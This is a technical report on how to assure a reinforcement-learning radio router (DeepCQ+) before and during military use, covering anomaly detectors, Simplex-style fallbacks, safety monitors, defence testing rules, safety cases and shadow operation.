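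There appears to be no published proof about a learned router for multi-hop radio networks, and no regret-based search for its failures. The closest work deals with wired networks:

- Namyar, Schapira and colleagues, in *End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems*, searched for bad cases in a learned system that distributes traffic over a network's paths. They found that it could perform six times worse than the best possible solution. Their tool does not need an exact model of every component.
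- *Weighted NetKAT* (2026) checks the reliability of multi-hop routes in a fixed configuration. In one example, it found a node that sent packets back through a city they had just come from. After a correction, it proved that no route would fail more than 10 per cent of the time.
- *From Intents to Algorithms* (2026) avoids verifying the automatically generated part of its system. That part may only rank paths that have already passed a check, and a separate, trusted program enforces the hard limits.

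The last approach would suit DeepCQ+. A few lines of hand-written code could force a broadcast after five silent attempts, so the original property, with the word "never", would hold whatever the neural network did.

A regret-based search also looks feasible for a router. The outer program would control movement, traffic and interference, and the simulator would run DeepCQ+, CQ+, OLSR, AODV and simple flooding in each scenario. The main drawback is computing time, because the simulator must run the whole network separately for each protocol in every scenario.

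The search could find only failures that the simulator can produce and the feasible limits allow. Hè and colleagues give a maximum packet loss of 0.01 per cent as an example of such a limit. That limit may be reasonable for a data centre, but at Dartmouth more than half of the beacons failed to arrive, even on the flat part of the field. A proof about a single decision does not depend on the simulator in this way. It covers any cause that produces the stated inputs, including a jammer that nobody has modelled, but it does not show whether the packet arrives.

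## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and falling back

Tests, searches and proofs all take place before deployment. After deployment, a separate program on each radio could look for signs that conditions have changed, and a simpler router could take over when it finds them. DeepADMR, built by DeepCQ+'s developers, is the detection half of such a system. The approach helps only if the detector reacts to harmful changes in time and the simpler router then does better than the learned one would. Both are harder in a radio network than in a single machine.

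### How DeepADMR detects a change

DeepADMR uses only quantities that a node can calculate by itself. The original DeepCQ+ reward depended on whether the packet reached its destination, which a relay in the field usually cannot find out. Yahja and colleagues therefore retrained the policy with a reward based on the node's own ACKs:

reward = w₁ × [exactly one ACK] − w₂ × (ACKs beyond the first) − w₃ × [no ACK] + w₄ × [ACK from the destination]

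As before, each square bracket is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise.

Training also produces a *value network*, a second neural network that predicts the return from the node's current observation. A router does not need it to choose actions, but DeepADMR keeps it on the radio. After each step, the node calculates its TD error:

TD error = V(before) − reward − γ × V(after)

Here V is the value network's predicted return. Suppose V is 20 before B sends a packet. B receives one ACK, worth a reward of 1, and V becomes 19.2. With γ = 0.99, the TD error is 20 − 1 − 0.99 × 19.2, or about 0. If no ACK arrives, the reward might be −1 and V might fall to 15, which gives a TD error of about 6.

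One large error proves little, so DeepADMR accumulates evidence. The developers first run the network in normal conditions and store the TD errors. In the field, the node measures how far its latest TD error is from the nearest stored values. It then calculates p, the share of stored values that are at least as far from their own nearest neighbours. A small p means that such an isolated value was rare in normal conditions. The node turns p into a score and adds it to a running sum that cannot fall below zero:

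new sum = max(0, old sum + log(a / p))

The user chooses the level a. The score is positive when p is below a and negative when p is above it. The node raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold, h. With a = 0.05 and h = 3, two short sequences give different results:

| p-values | Scores | Running sum | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.01 | 1.6, 1.6 | 1.6, 3.2 | Yes |
| 0.01, 0.2, 0.02 | 1.6, −1.4, 0.9 | 1.6, 0.2, 1.1 | No |

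The ordinary value in the middle of the second sequence cancels most of the evidence before it. The paper's wording could also mean that only unusual values change the sum, but then the sum would never fall and every node would eventually raise an alarm.

Engineers have used cumulative sums to detect lasting changes since the 1950s. The classic version requires knowing the probability distribution of the data both before and after the change. DeepADMR needs only examples of normal operation, so nobody has to predict what an anomaly will look like.

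A threshold of h = 3 would be too low in practice. A single value with p below 0.0025 reaches it, and in normal conditions one value in 400 is that unusual. Over 3,000 time slots, each node would raise about seven false alarms from single values alone. With h = 10, a single value would raise an alarm only if it were a 1-in-440,000 event, but a steady run of p = 0.01 would take seven steps to raise one instead of two.

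### The jamming and 50-node tests

Yahja and colleagues trained the policy on 12-node networks without jamming, and varied speed, area and traffic within set ranges. They wanted the detector to ignore that variation and react only to more fundamental changes. They tested it with a jammer near the sender that blocked only the ACKs, and in a 50-node network.

In both tests, the TD errors stayed unusual long enough to raise the running sum. For each test, the paper plots the share of anomalies detected against the share of normal cases that cause a false alarm, as the threshold varies. Yahja and colleagues conclude that the detector is effective. They also list faster movement and heavier traffic among the changes it can detect, but the curves cover only jamming and network size.

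A user has to choose a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms, and even a good choice can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the detector catches 95 per cent of jamming attacks and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of normal hours. If jamming occurs in one hour out of 100, only about 16 per cent of alarms will be real.

The paper does not report how long the detector took to raise an alarm, nor does it compare the detector with a simple count of missing ACKs, which might have detected the jammer just as well. The stored TD errors also came from the simulator. At Dartmouth, more than half of all beacons failed to arrive on an ordinary afternoon. If losses in the field are normally that high and the simulator's were low, the sums could rise from the first minute and stay high. The developers could instead collect the normal data in an exercise, if they could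 confirm that the router was working well there.

DeepADMR also has no planned response to an alarm. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) recommends deciding beforehand what to do immediately after an alarm, how to assess its impact and how to correct the problem. It also recommends measurable requirements, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of a general demand for a "robust" detector.

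### Good detectors can be slow

Researchers often summarise a detection curve by the area under it. This equals the chance that the detector scores a random abnormal moment higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, show that a detector with a large area can still raise its alarm very late. They tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of fault. The detector with the largest average area, 0.874, took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, out of the 334 that remained after the fault began. Its threshold was the highest score from a set of normal runs, a very cautious setting. Another detector had an area of 0.839 and took 49 steps.

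In a later study, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, the same team compared 15 detectors in six environments. They set the thresholds so that about 5 per cent of normal steps raised an alarm. The fastest detector then took 11 steps on average to raise an alarm. That is less than twice as fast as a detector that raised alarms independently at random in 5 per cent of steps, which would take about 20.

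Two detectors that accumulate evidence, as DeepADMR does, took 132 and 183 steps to raise an alarm. They monitored observations, whereas DeepADMR monitors TD errors, so the result does not show that DeepADMR is slow. It does show why DeepADMR's developers need to measure its delay, since a patrol gets little benefit from an alarm if its router takes three minutes to react to an ambush.

Eight of the 15 detectors also appeared to detect a change in runs without a fault, because their scores drifted during the episode. A unit that starts in one car park and slowly spreads across a valley could cause a similar drift in a router's scores. Mittag and colleagues corrected for the drift in their detectors' scores by comparing each score with normal scores from the same moment in other runs. They could do this because all their episodes followed a similar course, which real missions often do not.

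### Three signals for switching to a simple rule

Rotman and colleagues connected their detectors to a fallback. Because their video controller, Pensieve, usually lost to a simple rule called Buffer-Based in new conditions, they made the system switch to that rule when a measure of uncertainty stayed high. They compared three such measures:

- *State novelty* compares recent network speeds with those in the training data. A program draws a boundary around most of the training data, and the system switches after three observations in a row fall outside it.
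- *Policy disagreement* uses five controllers that trained on the same data but started from different random weights. The system switches when the differences between their choices vary too much over several steps.
- *Value disagreement* uses a single controller with five value networks, and applies the same test to their predictions.

To compare the three versions fairly, Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds so that all three did equally well in familiar conditions. In those conditions, they all beat Buffer-Based but did worse than Pensieve with no fallback, because chance variation sometimes caused an unnecessary switch to the fallback.

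Rotman and colleagues then tested 30 combinations of training and test data from different datasets. All three versions had a better worst case, average and median than Pensieve alone. State novelty had the best worst case and average. Value disagreement had the best single result, since it could leave Pensieve in charge in new conditions if the value networks still agreed. Policy disagreement had a lower average than a controller that picked picture qualities at random. They suspect that the five controllers had learned different but equally good strategies, so they disagreed even in familiar conditions. The threshold then had to be so high that the system failed to react to real changes.

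State novelty also took the least time to train, at less than eight seconds, compared with about four hours for each value network and eight hours for each controller.

Whether such a switch is worthwhile depends on how often unfamiliar conditions occur. Suppose a learned router delivers 95 per cent of packets in familiar conditions and 60 per cent in unfamiliar ones, while a simple router delivers 90 and 80 per cent. A combination of the two with an imperfect detector might deliver 94 and 78 per cent. The combination would then deliver more packets than either router alone if conditions were unfamiliar between about 5 per cent and two-thirds of the time.

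### A harmless alarm and a silent failure

DeepADMR and state novelty react to unfamiliar conditions whether or not they are harmful. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested a small neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart, changing the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of these settings, the movements were very unlike those in training, but the pole stayed up. A novelty detector could have raised an alarm and replaced a controller that was still working.

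The 50-node test of DeepADMR may be a similar case, because unusual TD errors do not necessarily mean poor delivery. If delivery was still good, switching to CQ+ would have added transmissions for no benefit.

Even an improvement in conditions can cause an alarm. Suppose a drone arrives above the town and relays packets for everyone. B then gets an ACK for every packet, including those its value network predicted would fail. DeepADMR counts these unexpected successes as much as unexpected failures, because it measures how far a TD error is from the stored values but ignores the direction. Counting only results that were worse than predicted would prevent such alarms.

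A harmful change can also leave the TD errors normal. Suppose the enemy captures C and reprograms it to acknowledge every packet, report high confidence in its route to D, and then discard the packet. B receives exactly one ACK each time, as its value network predicts, so the TD errors stay near zero even though nothing sent through C arrives. The original reward depended on deliveries and would have reflected the loss. Yahja and colleagues replaced it because nodes could not calculate it in the field. That change made DeepADMR possible, but it also prevents DeepADMR from detecting this attack.

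A failure that the value network predicts doesn't trigger an alarm either. Suppose B has lost all its routes, so it can't send anything, and it receives a reward of −1 at every step. If its value network correctly predicts that this will continue, then with γ = 0.99 the predicted return is −100 both before and after each step, and the TD error is −100 + 1 + 99 = 0.

Outdated observations are also hard to detect. In the lunar lander tests, Mittag and colleagues replaced the current observations with ones up to ten steps old, each of which looked plausible on its own. The best detector had an area under the curve of only 0.70 and took 323 of the 334 remaining steps to raise an alarm. Entries in a router's tables go out of date in much the same way when ACKs stop arriving, so DeepADMR's developers should include this fault in their tests.

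### Predicting the failure itself

Lin and colleagues propose monitoring safety directly. The user sets a requirement, for example that a car stay at least 0.3 metres from every wall. A neural network predicts the car's next five positions from its last five, and the monitor calculates the smallest margin by which the predicted positions meet the requirement. If the closest of them is 0.45 metres from a wall, the margin is 0.15 metres. For a router, the requirement could be that at least 80 per cent of packets arrive, and a forecast of 85 per cent would leave a margin of 5 percentage points.

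Because the prediction may be wrong, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the margin is smaller than an error allowance. It adjusts this allowance by adaptive conformal prediction, which increases it after predictions that were too optimistic. The method limits how often predictions are too optimistic by more than the allowance, regardless of how conditions change. With the settings Lin and colleagues used, the fraction of steps with such errors is at most 0.1 + 21/T over T steps, which is 31 per cent over 100 steps and 10.7 per cent over 3,000. These limits apply to the period as a whole, so many of the errors could fall in the first moments of an attack.

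Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated car that measures distances with 21 laser beams. These are the results with five of the beams missing:

| Monitor | Violations predicted | Correct alarms | Average warning (out of 5 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 48% | 100% | 2.9 |
| With the allowance | 56% | 92% | 3.1 |
| With the allowance and further training | 94% | 76% | 4.8 |

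The allowance alone helped only a little. Most of the improvement came from training the prediction network further on data from the new conditions, and a unit would not have such data when an attack begins. In another test, with five other cars on a race track, the full method predicted 98 per cent of violations, but 41 per cent of its alarms were false.

For a router, the larger problem is measuring whether its packets arrive. Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor has error-free information about the car and its surroundings, but B has no such information about deliveries to D. If senders number their packets, D can count the gaps and report them, but the reports have to cross the same network. If no packets arrive at all, D may have no sign that A is trying to reach it. Regular numbered test messages would solve this, since D could detect when one was missing at its fixed time, but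 they would take up capacity on a slow channel.

Such a monitor could still detect the captured radio, because D would register the missing packets. It would react later than a monitor that tracks a node's own ACKs, so a network might need both.

### The Simplex design

Control engineers commonly organise the handover using the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the architecture as a complement to testing and verification, because neither can cover everything a system will encounter.

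For example, a fast but unverified program can sort a list, and a short check can then test whether the items are in order and none are missing. If the check fails, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

This works because the check happens before anyone uses the result, and because the slow program can always start again from the original list. A router lacks both advantages. B can check whether a broadcast was a good decision only after the transmission, if at all. By the time the fallback takes over, the network may be in a much worse state.

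The monitor therefore has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) explains that this limits how freely the other controller can act. If a car needs 30 metres to brake, the monitor has to hand over control before an obstacle is closer than that.

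A router's equivalent could be a limit on queue length. If 300 packets of 500 bytes are waiting to use the NATO narrowband channel that Berg simulated, a new packet at the back waits a minute, whichever router is in use. If messages lose their value after a minute, the system has to switch to the fallback well before the queues reach that length, or the fallback must be able to discard copies.

Jäger and colleagues used several safe controllers for a mobile robot and chose between them according to the situation. This helped the robot recover and gave the high-performance controller more freedom. Having several fallbacks is also attractive for radio networks, where no single fallback suits every problem. Flooding, for example, can get a message past broken links but makes congestion worse. To choose the right fallback, the monitor would have to identify what had gone wrong, which is harder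 than detecting a problem.

Routing also lacks the provably safe fallback that the Simplex design requires. Engineers can sometimes prove that a simple controller will keep a robot stable, but nobody can prove that OLSR or CQ+ will deliver a packet to a node behind a ridge. A hand-written fallback may be easier to understand and have a longer record of use, but using it in a Simplex design does not make it safe.

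A node that has fallen back to CQ+ also needs a way to determine when to return to DeepCQ+. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a decision module that restores the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable. DeepADMR could not easily detect when to do this while CQ+ was running. Its value network predicts the return that DeepCQ+ would earn, and CQ+ makes different decisions, so the TD errors could look unusual even in familiar conditions. The developers would need a second set of normal data, recorded with CQ+ running. They would also want a stricter threshold for returning to DeepCQ+ than for leaving it, or a minimum waiting time, so that nodes did not keep switching back and forth.

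### When every radio decides for itself

Pensieve can switch to its fallback without coordinating with other systems because it controls a single video stream. In a mobile ad hoc network, each node has its own detector, which relies on that node's observations. A jammer might affect three radios out of 30 while the rest work normally.

If one node's alarm switches the whole network to the fallback, even a low false-alarm rate per node can cause frequent needless switches. Suppose each of 30 nodes has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in any hour. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is 26 per cent, so the network would switch needlessly about every four hours. Requiring alarms from a majority of nodes would prevent most of these switches, but a jammer affecting only three radios would then never trigger the fallback.

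Letting each node switch alone avoids the vote, but it works only if the two routing protocols are compatible. Suppose B falls back to OLSR while C continues with DeepCQ+. C does not send the hello and topology messages that OLSR needs, so B cannot compute a route through C even though the radio link between them works. If half the nodes switch, the network may split in two, with each half unable to use the other's relays.

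The nodes could agree to switch together, but the order to do so has to travel over the failing network. At Dartmouth, a laptop received about 44 per cent of the others' beacons. At that rate, if losses were independent, five repetitions of an order would have a 94 per cent chance of reaching any one node, but only a 19 per cent chance of reaching all 29 other nodes. Ten repetitions would raise the second figure to 92 per cent. Real losses are not independent, and a radio next to a jammer might miss all ten. The sender would not know which nodes had missed the order unless they all replied, and replies can get lost too.

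A node could switch if it had not received a regular "all is well" message for, say, five minutes. Nodes that lost contact would then switch without needing an order to reach them. But nodes still receiving the message would not switch, and the two groups might be unable to communicate when they met again.

The fallback can also be kept running in the background, so that its routes are ready when needed. If the fallback is OLSR, this uses network capacity all the time. If 30 nodes within range of one another each send a 50-byte hello every two seconds, the hellos alone use 6 kilobits per second, or 30 per cent of the payload capacity in Berg's simulations.

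DeepCQ+ has an advantage here because it can fall back to CQ+, which would be easier to introduce than any other fallback. The two protocols use the same tables, ACKs and rule for choosing the next hop, so a node can replace the neural network's broadcast probability with the one from CQ+'s formula and continue to exchange packets with its neighbours without announcing the change.

Falling back to CQ+ would be a poor remedy for a jammer that blocks only the ACKs, because CQ+ responds to missing ACKs by broadcasting more. If node B sends more copies after switching, its neighbours also face conditions that differ from those in training, where every node ran the learned policy. Their TD errors could then become unusual too, and one alarm could set off others across the network.

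An enemy might also cause alarms deliberately. Blocking a few ACKs takes much less effort than jamming a network continuously, and it could make the nodes switch to a fallback router that transmits more or is easier to attack. If the radios accept orders to switch, they need a way to reject forged ones. Developers should therefore test the detector, the fallback and the switching rule together, with someone trying to trigger the switch at the worst moment.

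### Limiting what the policy can decide

A fallback is less important if the learned policy cannot do much damage. The only mistakes DeepCQ+'s neural network can make are broadcasting too often or too rarely. A router that learns to choose the next hop can make worse mistakes, such as sending a packet in a loop. In one of Park and colleagues' tests, packets made an average of 584 hops. DeepCQ+ nodes detect duplicate packets, which is meant to prevent such loops.

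At worst, broadcasting too often performs about as badly as flooding. On the narrowband channel, where 30 nodes share one frequency, flooding could deliver ten 500-byte packets a minute, compared with 100 over three-hop routes. The harm is limited, but if the unit needed to send 50 messages a minute, most would still not get through.

Broadcasting too rarely has no such limit. If B has another good route in its tables, it will try that route after a few missed ACKs. But if every route has gone stale, B may have to broadcast to find a new one, and DeepCQ+ lacks CQ+'s guaranteed minimum probability of broadcasting.

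Hand-written code could add such a minimum. If it were 5 per cent, B would need 59 attempts, or about 12 seconds of transmission time, for a 95 per cent chance of at least one broadcast. A better minimum would be half of CQ+'s broadcast probability. This minimum would approach 50 per cent as confidence disappears, and five more attempts would then have a 97 per cent chance of including a broadcast. Like REGUARD's rules, either minimum would leave the policy's weights unchanged.

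The code could also limit how often each radio broadcasts. If each of 30 radios makes at most two broadcasts a minute, broadcasts of 500-byte packets can occupy no more than 12 seconds of every minute. This protects the channel from a faulty policy, but it also prevents a sound policy from broadcasting more when many links break at once. Tighter limits make DeepCQ+ more like a fixed rule and reduce how much it can save compared with CQ+.

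Limits on the neural network do not prevent mistakes elsewhere in the router. When the jammer near B blocks the ACKs from C, the best response may be to keep sending single copies to C, which is still delivering them. Even if the policy correctly chooses unicast every time, the hand-written tables will rank E above C after a few missing ACKs, and the router will send the packets to E instead. If E has no working route to D, the packets are lost.

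## What evidence should precede use in critical networks

The fourth premise of the argument against relying on test scores is that lost performance is harmful in tactical use and that retraining comes too late to prevent it. If failures did little harm or were easy to correct on the spot, a unit could test the router by using it. The amount of evidence a buyer should demand therefore depends on how much harm a failure does, how soon someone notices it and how long the repair takes.

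### Failures that nobody notices

Many tactical messages are short and routine, and losing them is dangerous partly because the loss leaves no visible sign. If A's position report does not reach D, the map at D still shows A at its last known position, and an artillery officer there may believe the ground A has just entered is empty. Silence from a patrol can mean either that it has nothing to report or that its reports are not getting through.

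Suppose each vehicle reports its position every 30 seconds and losses are independent. If the delivery ratio falls from 95 to 50 per cent, the average time between received reports rises from 32 to 60 seconds. The map keeps updating, so the change is easy to miss. But the chance that four given reports in a row are lost, which leaves the position more than two minutes out of date, rises from 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 16.

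The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with operational performance. Router trials should therefore also record operational results, such as how old the positions on a commander's map are.

A repaired policy could be sent to the radios quickly. Judging by its published layer sizes, DeepCQ+ has about 550 weights, which would occupy the NATO narrowband channel for less than a second per hop. Finding out what has changed and testing the new policy would take longer, and the testing is needed because even Park and colleagues' small correction lengthened delays in another scenario.

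Retraining comes too late for anything that changes during a mission, although a unit may have time for it when the new conditions last for weeks.

### Refusing a better router also has a cost

A supporter of learned routers can reply that the old router loses messages too. At Dartmouth, insisting on AODV would have lowered the delivery rate by 27 percentage points compared with ODMRP. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody investigates the messages that a rejected router would have delivered.

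Suppose a new router delivers 2 percentage points more of its packets than the old one in familiar conditions and 30 points less in unfamiliar ones. The new router delivers more overall if conditions are unfamiliar less than 6.3 per cent of the time. If a packet lost in unfamiliar conditions matters five times as much, because those conditions often coincide with an attack, the new router is better only if they occur less than 1.3 per cent of the time.

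The reply is a good argument against rejecting every learned router, but it does not justify relying on the test score. That score provides only the 2 points, so the 30 points and the frequency of unfamiliar conditions have to come from other evidence. DeepCQ+'s gain in delivery ratio over CQ+ is too small to justify much additional risk, although its lower overhead could matter more on a channel that is already full.

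A unit can also reduce the harm from a failure without improving the router. On the narrowband channel, flooding a 50-byte warning through 30 radios takes about 0.6 seconds of transmission time. The unit could therefore always flood short, urgent messages in addition to sending them through the learned router.

### What current rules cover

The closest official match is the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing (trials in realistic use) of AI-enabled military systems. The manual explicitly does not apply to reinforcement learning, though the department intends to update it once test procedures for such systems mature. Its requirements would still suit a learned router. It requires independent test data that developers never receive, including examples from outside the training distribution. It also requires a monitoring plan, criteria for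 retesting after fielding, and support for reverting to earlier versions or safer modes.

A router would still come under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which covers operational testing of defence systems in general. A radio programme therefore has to test its router, but has no binding procedures for testing the learned part.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers reinforcement learning but leaves a fuller discussion to later editions. It advises government test teams on the engineering tests that come before operational trials, and recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Testers following a standard plan choose a set of test points and assume that performance changes smoothly between them, which tends to make machine learning look more predictable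 than it is. The guidebook therefore recommends searching for failures between the points. It adds that the automated search tools all depend on an accredited simulator, which is hard to provide for a mobile radio network.

A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers systems that act with little or no human involvement. A router fits that description, but this volume is also only guidance.

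The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is stricter but covers only weapons. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that selects targets and decides when to strike. Even this wider definition would probably exclude a router, which decides only how a message travels.

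The memorandum also ordered governance policies for AI in national security systems within 90 days, or by early September, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). American law generally counts military command networks as national security systems, so those policies would cover a router even though the weapons directive does not.

War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* describes a board, created under the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, that can waive testing requirements not set by law. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that the Pentagon also plans to revise its weapon-system test policies by the end of 2026.

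Practice can also fall short of policy. In October 2026, the GAO published a survey of ten officials, each involved in a different military AI project. Three did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

NATO's Principles of Responsible Use, adopted in 2021 and revised in July 2024, apply to AI in defence generally, including reinforcement learning routers. As quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website, they call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. An engineer could not derive a pass mark for a router from these principles.

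European rules mostly do not cover military radios. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a learned component will operate, but the agency regulates civil aviation. The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A fire brigade that used the same router could not rely on this exemption. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or water, gas, heating or electricity supply. A brigade's radio network might count, depending on its role. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for these uses to 2 December 2027.

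### Declaring an operating domain

No binding procedure exists for this kind of router, so the developer has to build the case for using it. Hodge and colleagues describe the most common format, a *safety case*, which combines documented evidence with a structured argument. It must be approved before deployment, and the developer must maintain it for as long as the system is in use. Its claims apply only within the operating domain, the stated conditions in which the system is approved for use.

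The policy may not have learned to handle every condition inside this domain. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car built for Europe that may fail to recognise a rare European road sign because few training images included it. Similarly, a domain with separate limits on speed and radio range would have included the sparse networks of slow nodes in which Park and colleagues' router wasted transmissions.

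Testers therefore need to try combinations of limits. Five quantities, each at its lowest or highest permitted value, give 32 combinations. Testers can try all of them, but failures may also occur between the extremes, so they also need to test random points inside the domain.

Someone also has to be able to tell when the network leaves its domain. A radio can measure its own speed, queue and share of missing ACKs, but it cannot easily measure the total number of radios or the distance to a jammer. An operator may know how many radios the unit brought, and an intelligence officer may have an estimate of enemy jamming. A limit that nobody can check offers little protection, so the developer should test well beyond it.

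A self-driving car that leaves its domain can often stop at the roadside, but a tactical network must keep routing traffic because soldiers still need their radios. The approval should therefore state which router takes over outside the learned router's domain and what evidence supports using it.

### An assurance argument for one router

A hypothetical router has a frozen policy like DeepCQ+'s and falls back to CQ+. Its developer claims that in at least 99 per cent of runs within the operating domain, it delivers 80 per cent or more of the packets that some protocol could have delivered. The requirements below are invented, and a real programme would have to derive its own from its missions.

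| Evidence | Requirement | Premise it answers | Doubt it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 10 to 30 radios, up to 60 km/h, stated traffic and terrain | Field conditions differ from tests | A unit may leave the domain without noticing |
| New mechanisms | 300 runs without a failure for each of several mechanisms absent from training, reported separately | A score is an average; the loss has no known limit | Mechanisms that nobody thought of |
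| Comparison | At most 3 points worse than CQ+ under any tested shift | The loss has no known limit | Both routers may fail together |
| Emulation and field trials | Real radios, with a team playing the enemy | Field conditions differ from tests | A real enemy may act differently |
| Monitor | Detects at least 90% of harmful faults within 30 seconds | Retraining comes too late | Faults unlike those in the tests |
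| Fallback | Restores 70% delivery within a minute of the alarm | The loss is costly | Faults that defeat both routers |
| Renewed approval | New weights, new radios or a new kind of jamming | Field conditions differ from tests | Someone has to notice the change |

The new mechanisms could include a jammer that blocks only ACKs, links that work in one direction, and relays that acknowledge packets and then discard them. The 300 runs without a failure for each mechanism match the claim, since they put the failure rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A separate team should build these tests and keep them from the developers, as the American manual requires for independent test data. The testers also need other mechanisms in reserve, in case the developers retrain the router after a failed test.

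If the router passes with ten hidden mechanisms, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to successive systems would give it a 92 per cent chance of passing with an eleventh. This assumes that the eleventh resembles the first ten, and an enemy has good reason to pick one that does not.

The comparison is straightforward in a simulator or emulator, where each protocol can be tested under the same movements, traffic and jamming. It should include a protocol that reacts differently to missing ACKs, because the learned router and CQ+ share a weakness in how they react to them. Testers cannot repeat a field trial run exactly, but they could choose at random which router to use each hour. This is easy here because the learned router and CQ+ are compatible.

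Even so, small differences take a long time to confirm. If the delivery ratio typically varies by 10 points from hour to hour, measuring the difference between the routers to within 2 points takes about 190 hours with each, or 16 days of continuous operation in total. A more realistic plan is to use the field trial to confirm that the new router is not much worse than the old one, and the emulator to estimate any small advantage.

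To measure the monitor's miss rate, testers have to introduce faults and count how many it fails to detect in time. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 10 per cent of faults takes 29 faults with no misses, or 46 with one miss. Only faults that reduce delivery should count, since the monitor doesn't need to detect harmless changes. Testers should also report the false-alarm rate from the same trial, because a monitor that raised an alarm constantly would miss no faults.

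The separate results then have to support the overall claim. Suppose harmful conditions occur in 10 per cent of hours, the monitor misses 10 per cent of them, and the fallback fails in 20 per cent of those it detects. Service is then poor in

0.10 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 2.8 per cent

of hours, compared with 10 per cent without the monitor and fallback. But the failure rates depend on the kind of fault. If every harmful hour involves a jammer that blocks ACKs, falling back to CQ+ may fail nearly every time, and the 2.8 per cent becomes almost 10 again. The developer should therefore make this calculation separately for each type of fault.

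If the router met all these requirements, a commander would have good grounds to use it for routine traffic within its domain. The network should keep a second way to deliver urgent messages, such as flooding, until the router has a record in the field.

### Letting the router advise before it acts

In *shadow operation*, a new system runs on live data and logs what it would have done, while the old system stays in control. DeepCQ+ is well suited to this because it takes its inputs from the tables that CQ+ already keeps. Each radio in a CQ+ network could calculate DeepCQ+'s broadcast probability for every packet and store it without using it. DeepCQ+ has only about 550 weights, so this would take little computing power. The logs could stay on the radio until the unit returned.

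The logs would show how often field inputs fall outside the training range and where the two routers' decisions differ most. If DeepCQ+ would almost never have broadcast during an hour when many links were breaking, engineers could investigate before its decisions caused any messages to be lost. The logs would provide direct evidence about whether field conditions differ from the tests, at almost no risk to the network.

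The logs cannot show directly what would have happened if DeepCQ+ had been in control. If CQ+ broadcast a packet that DeepCQ+ would have sent to C alone, nobody observed whether C would have delivered it.

Because CQ+ chooses at random with known probabilities, engineers can partly correct for this by giving each logged result a weight:

weight = DeepCQ+'s probability of the action taken ÷ CQ+'s probability of that action

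If CQ+ had a 20 per cent chance of broadcasting and DeepCQ+ would have had a 5 per cent chance, a unicast gets a weight of 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, and a broadcast gets 0.25. The weighted average estimates, for example, how often DeepCQ+'s choices would have received an ACK. This works for the immediate result of a single decision. Over a whole run, the weights multiply, and 100 unicasts in a row would have a combined weight of about 29 million, so a few unusual runs would dominate the estimate.

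Shadow operation also doesn't show how DeepCQ+'s decisions would affect later queues and routes. A cautious next step would be to let it control a random 5 per cent of decisions, then gradually more. Problems that appear only when most radios use it, such as broadcasts that set off further broadcasts, would still not show up until late in this process.

### Audits that remain valid when conditions change

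Checking a random sample of current results avoids relying on approval based on past data, which can become outdated. Manoharan (2026) applies this idea to power grids in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*. Grid operators must check that the failure of any one line will not overload the others. Running a full calculation for every possible failure after each control decision takes too long, so operators use a fast approximation to decide which failures don't need one. The approximation can be badly wrong when a new controller runs the grid in an unfamiliar way.

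Manoharan's method works in four steps:

1. The fast approximation gives every possible line failure a danger score.
2. The full calculation checks a random sample of these failures.
3. The results set a cut-off, chosen so that, with 90 per cent confidence, at most 15 per cent of the failures scoring below it would cause an overload.
4. The full calculation checks everything above the cut-off.

The guarantee holds even if the approximation is inaccurate or conditions differ from the past, because the sample comes from the grid's current state. A poor approximation only increases the number of failures that need the full calculation. In tests on three public grid models, the method avoided 29 to 75 per cent of the full calculations. On the largest grid, after conditions had changed, 67 per cent of the failures skipped by a cut-off based on old data would have caused overloads, compared with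 1.1 per cent for the audited method.

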